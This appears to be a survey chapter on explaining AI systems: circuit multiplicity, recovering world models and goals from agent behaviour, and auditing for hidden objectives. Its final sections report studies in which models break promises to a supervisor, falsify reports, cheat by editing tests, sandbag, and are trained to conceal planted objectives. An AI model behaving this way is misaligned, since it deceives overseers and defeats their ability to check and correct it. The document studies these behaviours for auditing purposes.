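An investigator with full access to the weights doesn't need to infer them, but still has to explain what they do. A well-known test case is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Researchers have trained small transformers to do this kind of addition on clocks with more hours, such as p = 59.

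Such a network can represent a number a as a point on a circle, at an angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number. In the "clock" algorithm, the network multiplies the coordinates of the two points, which adds their angles. The logit for each possible answer c is then proportional to

cos w(a + b − c)

which is largest for the correct answer. Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks use a different method, the "pizza" algorithm. It averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle at an angle of w(a + b)/2, and then doubles the angle. The logits become

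|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor appears because the average of two points on opposite sides of a circle lies near the centre, where its angle is hard to read. With p = 59 and k = 1, adding 10 to 10 gives a factor of 1, but adding 0 to 29 gives only 0.027. Networks use several values of k, so when the angle is hard to read on one circle, another can supply the answer.

Clock and pizza networks can therefore give the same correct answers, so distinguishing them by their outputs requires logits. Only the pizza network's logits shrink for particular differences between a and b. Query access with logits provides evidence about the mechanism here, but only because Zhong and colleagues had already worked out both algorithms and the logit pattern each would produce.

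Later work changed the description twice. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Zhong and colleagues had checked every possible input and confirmed that the network doubles the angle, but had not explained how. The 2024 paper interprets the doubling as a form of numerical integration.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) then argued that clocks and pizzas carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level. The algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows that any number from 0 to 11 can be identified from its remainders on division by 3 and by 4. In these networks, each group of neurons narrows down the answer approximately. For example, with p = 59 and k = 15, a neuron that responds strongly to one number also responds strongly to numbers 4 higher or lower, because 59/15 is nearly 4. The two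 kinds of network still differ in their individual steps, so whether they count as one mechanism or two depends on how much detail the explanation includes.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux and colleagues asked whether researchers' usual tests would lead to a unique explanation once the level of detail was fixed. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An explanation had to include the logical steps the network performs and where each one happens. Different sequences of steps can give the same result. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 but not both, or it could check whether the first is 1 without the second or the second without the first.

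In one of two searches, they looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate that fit its activity. They found an average of about 536 for each circuit, or more than 45,000 explanations in total.

The other way was to start with an algorithm and look for groups of neurons that matched its intermediate steps. To test a match, the researchers changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons and compared the outputs. With just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways of matching neurons to steps that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

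As the hidden layers widened from 2 to 5 neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm search. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, presumably because fewer neurons were idle. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

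These figures need care because XOR has only four possible input pairs, which makes the test easy to pass, and because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. They also acknowledge that language models may differ from networks this small. But more data would not have helped, since they knew every weight and could run any experiment, and the tests were still too weak to select one explanation.

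### Whether stricter standards narrow the choice

Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the goal is only to predict or control a network. They propose a stricter standard for those who want one, in which an explanation must account for all the network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough to single one out, since one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a different algorithm.

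Some of the variety may also be superficial. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the answer is D. They repeated the extraction using common, rare and intermediate tokens. The circuits had different connections, but circuits found with one set of tokens also worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of shared connections achieved at least 99% of a circuit's performance. The computation also still worked when they swapped internal activations between common and rare tokens.

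To check that these tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained six small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. The tests correctly found two mechanisms. The main result is still limited because the tests could miss small differences in accuracy and didn't examine individual features inside the model's components.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) was less reassuring. It varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis itself and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable in function. Both studies could be right, since they varied different things, and circuits might survive a change of inputs but not a change of method. However, *Certified Circuits* (2026), which seeks guarantees of stability, reports that even swapping some examples for equivalent ones can yield a substantially different circuit.

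*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) proposes two more requirements. A circuit should be consistent across inputs for the same task, and it should differ from the circuits for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of large components met the first requirement but failed the second, because they mostly contained the same blocks whatever the task. Circuits made of individual neurons met the second but failed the first.

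*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) provides the most detailed test of how many neurons an explanation needs. It examines questions with a hidden middle step, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question whose answer was the middle step. Across three language models, the model then ranked the middle step ("Simba") above the correct answer ("Scar") in 28 of 32 cases, but never did so when 12 random neurons were replaced instead.

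Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In the *Lion King* case, the smallest subset that changed the answer had 4, 8 or 7 neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the answer on their own.

Two separate groups of neurons that can each change the answer could still be part of one mechanism. The neurons' effects were nearly additive. If each of 12 neurons reduces the correct answer's lead by 0.6 and that lead is 3, any six neurons can change the answer, so two separate groups of six can each do it. If the lead is 5, changing the answer takes nine neurons, so any two successful groups must overlap. Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the lead was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was larger, although Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the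 data.

The kind of intervention also matters. In another experiment, a small language model answered questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because their activity was nearly the same for every question. The model's answers depended on this steady activity, but there was no sign that it carried information about a particular capital. An investigator who had only zeroed the neurons could easily have concluded that it did.

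## What an agent's choices reveal about its world model and goals

Beliefs and goals can explain an agent's behaviour, just as neurons and circuits can, and some methods infer those beliefs and goals from the agent's choices alone.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes a triangle whose corners are an environment, a goal and a policy, where two corners may determine the third. Planning derives a policy from the environment and the goal. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the goal from the policy and the environment. The paper adds the remaining side, which infers the environment from the policy and the goal. This recovers the agent's *world model*, meaning its predictions of what each action will lead to.

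An investigator with a log has only part of the agent's policy, and neither its world model nor its goals. The financial assistant's recommendation could have come from a false belief or a bad goal, and the investigator needs some knowledge of one to work out the other.

### A choice between two goals

Suppose a robot can push a door that opens with probability P at each push, and an investigator wants to know the robot's estimate of P. The investigator has the robot press one of two buttons and then push the door 20 times. The robot succeeds with button A if the door opens at most k times, and with button B if it opens more than k times. The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so its only decision is which button to press.

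If P is 0.3, the door opens at most 5 times with probability 0.42, and at most 6 times with probability 0.61. A competent robot therefore presses B when k is 5 and A when k is 6. Its choice changes at the median number of openings, and the investigator estimates P as (6 − ½)/20, or 0.275.

The theorem of Richens and colleagues covers environments with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state and doesn't act at random. Two numbers describe its competence. The depth n is the largest number of sub-goals, one after another, in the goals it can handle. The failure rate δ means that its chance of achieving any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The error in the estimate P̂ is then at most

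|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each push uses two sub-goals and the button uses one, so a depth of 51 allows 25 pushes. With δ = 0.04, the bound is 0.10 when P is 0.5. For a perfect agent, the formula reduces to the standard deviation of the share of openings in 25 pushes. By this measure, the investigator learns roughly as much about the door from the agent's choices as from 25 actual pushes.

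When P is 0.01, the bound is 0.02, twice the probability. A door with P = 0.01 stays shut through all 25 pushes 78% of the time, and one with P = 0.001 does so 98% of the time. For both doors, "at most k" is the better bet for every k, so a perfect agent makes the same choices. An agent's choices may therefore reveal nothing about a rare consequence of an action, such as the loss of a customer's files, even though that could be exactly what someone investigating a failure needs to know about.

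Incompetence matters less if the goals are long enough. If an agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but at goals of depth 2,001, the bound for P = 0.5 is 0.05. However, checking the failure rate requires knowing how well the best possible agent does, and that depends on the unknown environment. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing what a capable agent must have learned than for certifying a particular estimate.

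Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action need not have learned any of this. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one, put no limits on P. To open the door at once, the robot only has to know whether pushing works at least as well as pulling. The probabilities of success could be 0.9 for pushing and 0.1 for pulling, or 0.3 and 0.2, or equal, since either choice is then optimal.

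### A world with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the method on a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. This version compares a run of successes with a run of failures. If a door opens with probability P = 0.3 on each try, one opening (probability 0.30) is less likely than three failures in a row (0.34) but more likely than four (0.24). We can infer from a competent agent's preferences in these two comparisons that P is between 0.28 and 0.32.

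They trained agents on records of 500 to 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each length. The average errors in the recovered probabilities were:

| Greatest goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Goals deeper than 50 hardly reduced the error, probably because most of the remaining error was in the agents' own world models. A record of 10,000 steps contains about 100 tries of each action in each state. By a rough calculation, estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.03. The method seems to have recovered what the agents believed, including their mistakes. Richens and colleagues make the same point formally: if an agent acts competently according to its own world model, the algorithm returns that model, whether or not it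 is true. An investigator of the financial assistant would want this, because a false belief might have caused the failure.

The low average errors are encouraging because the theorem guaranteed nothing for these agents, each of which failed completely at some goals. But the researchers had built the agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that choices can reveal a model that is already there. Only the theorem supports the claim that capable agents must acquire a model, however they were trained.

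### Agents that act at random or see only part of the world

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided their failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between buttons A and B would succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, while knowing nothing about the door. For agents that don't randomise, he also proves that comparisons between a run of successes and a run of failures are enough, and that the error then shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n instead of 1/√n.

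Surprisingly, the result for partly hidden environments holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals have no time limit, so after pressing a button, a robot that wanders at random will eventually reach the door and push it often enough. The robot has to know how likely the door is to open, but not its own location. Cifuentes points out that this depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, and everything looked the same, the agent could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. It is still not known which parts of the environment could be recovered in less extreme cases.

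All these methods require an investigator who can assign the agent long, artificial goals that it understands and pursues. Ordinary logs contain the goals that users happened to choose, and many of those may call only for an immediate result.

### A model in the policy and a model in use

The theorem shows that the policy contains enough information to rebuild the environment. Richens and colleagues note that it doesn't show the agent uses that information, for instance to plan. A table listing the best action for every goal and history would contain the same information, without any step that predicts an outcome. The method can also miss an agent's accurate model if the agent plans so badly that its choices don't reflect it.

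An agent's choices also leave some causal relations undetermined. Suppose two warning lights, X and Y, always come on together. X could switch on Y within the same time step, or Y could switch on X. Both arrangements give the same probabilities for the next state, so an agent can plan for any goal without knowing which is true. The difference would matter only if someone disconnected one of the lights. The ambiguity arises because the model moves in whole time steps, so one variable can affect another within a step.

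Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues later concluded that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. To recover an agent's causal beliefs, an investigator would presumably have to change the environment as well as the assigned goals.

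### Many rewards for one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning usually represents a goal as a *reward function*, which assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each step from state s to state s′ by action a. The agent maximises the expected total reward, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) described the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

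Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes to the reward leave behaviour the same, assuming unlimited data and a known environment. One such change is *potential shaping*:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ can be any function of the state that is zero wherever the task ends. Suppose a courier travels from A through B to D, receives a reward of 10 on arrival at D and discounts by 0.9 per step. From A, the trip is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Now set Φ to 10 at B and zero elsewhere. The courier receives 9 for arriving at B and nothing for arriving at D, but pays 10 for turning back from B to A and 1 for each step it waits at B. The trip is still worth 9, and so is every other plan from A worth what it was before. Watching the courier can't reveal whether it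 values B for its own sake or only as a step on the way to D.

A second kind of change is in the probabilities of an action's outcomes. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes, which one agent values at 4 and 0 and another at −6 and 10. The average is 2 for both agents, so both prefer the action to a certain reward of 1. If the probability of the first outcome rises to 0.9, the averages become 3.6 and −4.4, and only the first agent still prefers the action. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a change in the environment alters the probabilities that follow an action, then for any average value, some reward function gives the action that value and still fits the old behaviour perfectly. Such reward functions are useless for predicting what the agent will do after the probabilities change.

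An agent that sometimes chooses the worse action can reveal how much it prefers the better one, whereas a perfect agent reveals only which action it prefers. Researchers commonly assume that the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βA), where A is the action's *advantage*, meaning its expected total reward relative to that of the best action. Under this assumption, an agent that chooses one of two actions 88% of the time values it 2/β more than the other. Skalse and colleagues show that if β is known, such an agent's choice probabilities determine its reward function up to potential shaping and changes that preserve the average reward. If β is unknown, the scale of the reward can't be determined either, just as the scale of a language model's logits can't be determined from its output probabilities when the temperature is unknown.

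*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) likewise reduces the ambiguity by assuming that the agent is rewarded for being unpredictable as well as for its results. In both cases the additional information comes from an assumption about how the agent turns its goal into actions. If that assumption were wrong, the inferred goal would be wrong too.

### Evidence from several environments

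Changing the odds separated the two agents that gambled, so an obvious remedy is to observe an agent in several environments. According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that observing an optimal agent under every possible set of transition probabilities determines its reward, except for its scale and an added constant.

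This can hold only for rewards of a restricted form, because potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. If the reward depends only on the current state, the courier's alternative is impossible, since it requires a different payment at B depending on where the courier goes next. The only shaping then possible is equivalent to adding a constant. An AI system's behaviour can't confirm the assumption that its goals have such a form.

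A log from one environment also provides little information about places the agent never goes. Skalse and colleagues show that an optimal agent's path constrains the rewards in unvisited states only by ruling out any high enough to have drawn the agent there.

### When the agent may be irrational

Armstrong and Mindermann drop the assumption that the agent pursues its goal well. They write the policy as p(R), where R is the reward and p is the *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. Any reward can then fit any policy, given a suitable planner.

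Three explanations of the financial assistant's behaviour then fit equally well:

- It wants to sell the fraudulent product and plans well.
- It wants to protect its clients, but always does the opposite of what that goal calls for.
- It wants nothing and follows a fixed rule that happens to recommend the product.

Observing the assistant in more environments would not separate the first two. Reversing both the reward and the planner cancels out everywhere.

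Choosing the simplest explanation probably won't identify an agent's actual goals. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Running any pair that fits produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. An explanation like the fixed rule takes hardly any more code than the policy, so it is among the simplest possible. A realistic account of someone's goals and biases is likely to be longer. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also takes very little code, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.

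This argument depends on the programming language, and the researchers call their main propositions only semi-formal. A little extra code can also matter in a Bayesian calculation. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, 10 extra bits make it about 1,000 times less probable. A simplicity prior might therefore favour the sensible goal over its reverse, but it would also favour the fixed rule over both.

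Someone who only wants to predict or restrain the assistant can ignore the difference between the sensible pair and the reversed pair, because both predict the same actions in every situation. But Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about machines that infer what people want in order to provide it, and it would be disastrous if such a machine inferred the reversed goal.

They argue that the investigator needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake, which can't be deduced from behaviour. People evidently share many of these, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. With an AI agent, tests with assigned tasks can also help somewhat. An agent that completes many different tasks on request is not simply ignoring the request. It could still, in theory, want every task to fail and be consistently bad at making that happen. It is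 reasonable to reject this explanation, but doing so relies on the investigator's assumptions, because the log is consistent with it.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Much of the practical concern is about goals that produce the same behaviour in the situations observed but different behaviour elsewhere. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training reinforces whatever scores well. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both goals lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

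Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, including company memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded one option and OpenAI's leadership preferred the other. In the second copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their choices. In terms of the triangle, they tried to hold the goal fixed, changed the world model and inferred the goal from the resulting change in policy.

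The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Training the beliefs into the model, instead of stating them in a prompt, reduced the risk that it would disbelieve them or recognise a test.

The documents had to describe both parties' preferences. In preliminary trials they described only one party's, and this approach failed on models whose goals the researchers already knew. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must want it too, and adopted it. A model that wants to help its users could similarly adopt a style because it infers their preference from the grader's. Giving the grader and another party conflicting preferences removes that explanation.

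To check the improved method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to the weak training of that model, whose original version already favoured the grader. Even so, a modest preference for the grader in a single model is uncertain evidence of its motive. Changes between versions of a model are better evidence, because any bias in the documents should affect all the versions in much the same way.

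The main experiment made such a comparison. It used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then complete its work only by breaking the promise. The share of promises broken was:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
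|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the leadership supposedly wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so the large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's trivial style preferences also shifted towards the grader's during the run, while the balance between the other parties changed comparatively little.

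Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points in a cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 15 and 2. The documents didn't mention this way of cheating, so the models had apparently learned something more general than how to edit tests.

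These results are good evidence that beliefs about the grader affected the models' behaviour, and that this effect grew during one training run. Both conclusions depend on the documents having changed little besides the intended beliefs, which the researchers didn't test broadly. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because the model might have failed to recall the documents during the task. The method also requires permission to train the model, which is much more than query access.

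As with the courier, it doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid being modified. The two might behave very differently when nobody is grading them, so telling them apart would require another experiment that changes what the model believes about the consequences of approval.

### Searching for a planted objective

Højmark and colleagues were looking for two particular motives, but an investigator of a real failure may not know what to look for. Researchers study this problem with *auditing games*, which *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes as tests of whether a tool can uncover knowledge or behaviour that a model has been trained to have but will not reveal when asked.

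Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to believe in 52 fictitious biases of reward models, the programs that score outputs during training. One was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. They then trained the model to conceal the biases. Three of four teams discovered the model's objective without being told it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another 2025 game, run by Taylor and colleagues, access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

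*Diff Mining* (2026) later looked for the tokens whose logits changed most when the chocolate-loving model was given its extra training. The list included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language involved in another of the model's biases. On Spanish text, the list included words for colours, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish. These words are useful clues, but an investigator would still have to work out that the model was trying to please a reward model. The comparison also requires logits from a version without the extra training, which an outsider may not have.

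Sheshadri and colleagues compared audits with and without internal access on a larger scale. They produced 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or opposition to AI regulation. Then they trained the models not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

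The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the target model. It used a second language model to write many fragments of text, which the target model then continued outside the usual conversation format. Tools that used the target model's activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. On models with the stronger kind, these tools slightly lowered the success rate on average.

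One hidden behaviour shows why the choice of inputs matters. The model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback but treated everyone else normally. Ordinary questioning rarely exposed this because nobody thought to pose as Anthropic staff. When the investigator had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. That suggested the right test, and the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

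Internal tools gave weaker results, but the activations did not necessarily contain less information. With a model that cheated on programming tests, an internal tool picked out features related to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable investigators may make better use of such evidence.

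*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports much better results with internal access. The researchers planted three objectives, including promoting an imaginary dessert called Lunaria Mousse, in each of two language models. They then ranked internal features by how much more active they were in conversations that displayed the objective than in ordinary ones. The feature for the planted objective came first in all six runs. However, the comparison started with conversations that already displayed the objective, so it tested whether the method could locate a known difference inside the model. Finding such conversations is often the harder part of an audit.

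Most of the success rates in these games also concern behaviour more than motive. To succeed against the flattering model, the investigator only had to report that it always flatters the user. It didn't have to find out whether the model flatters to please people, to satisfy a grader or from a habit learned in training. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that emerge on their own, because narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations.
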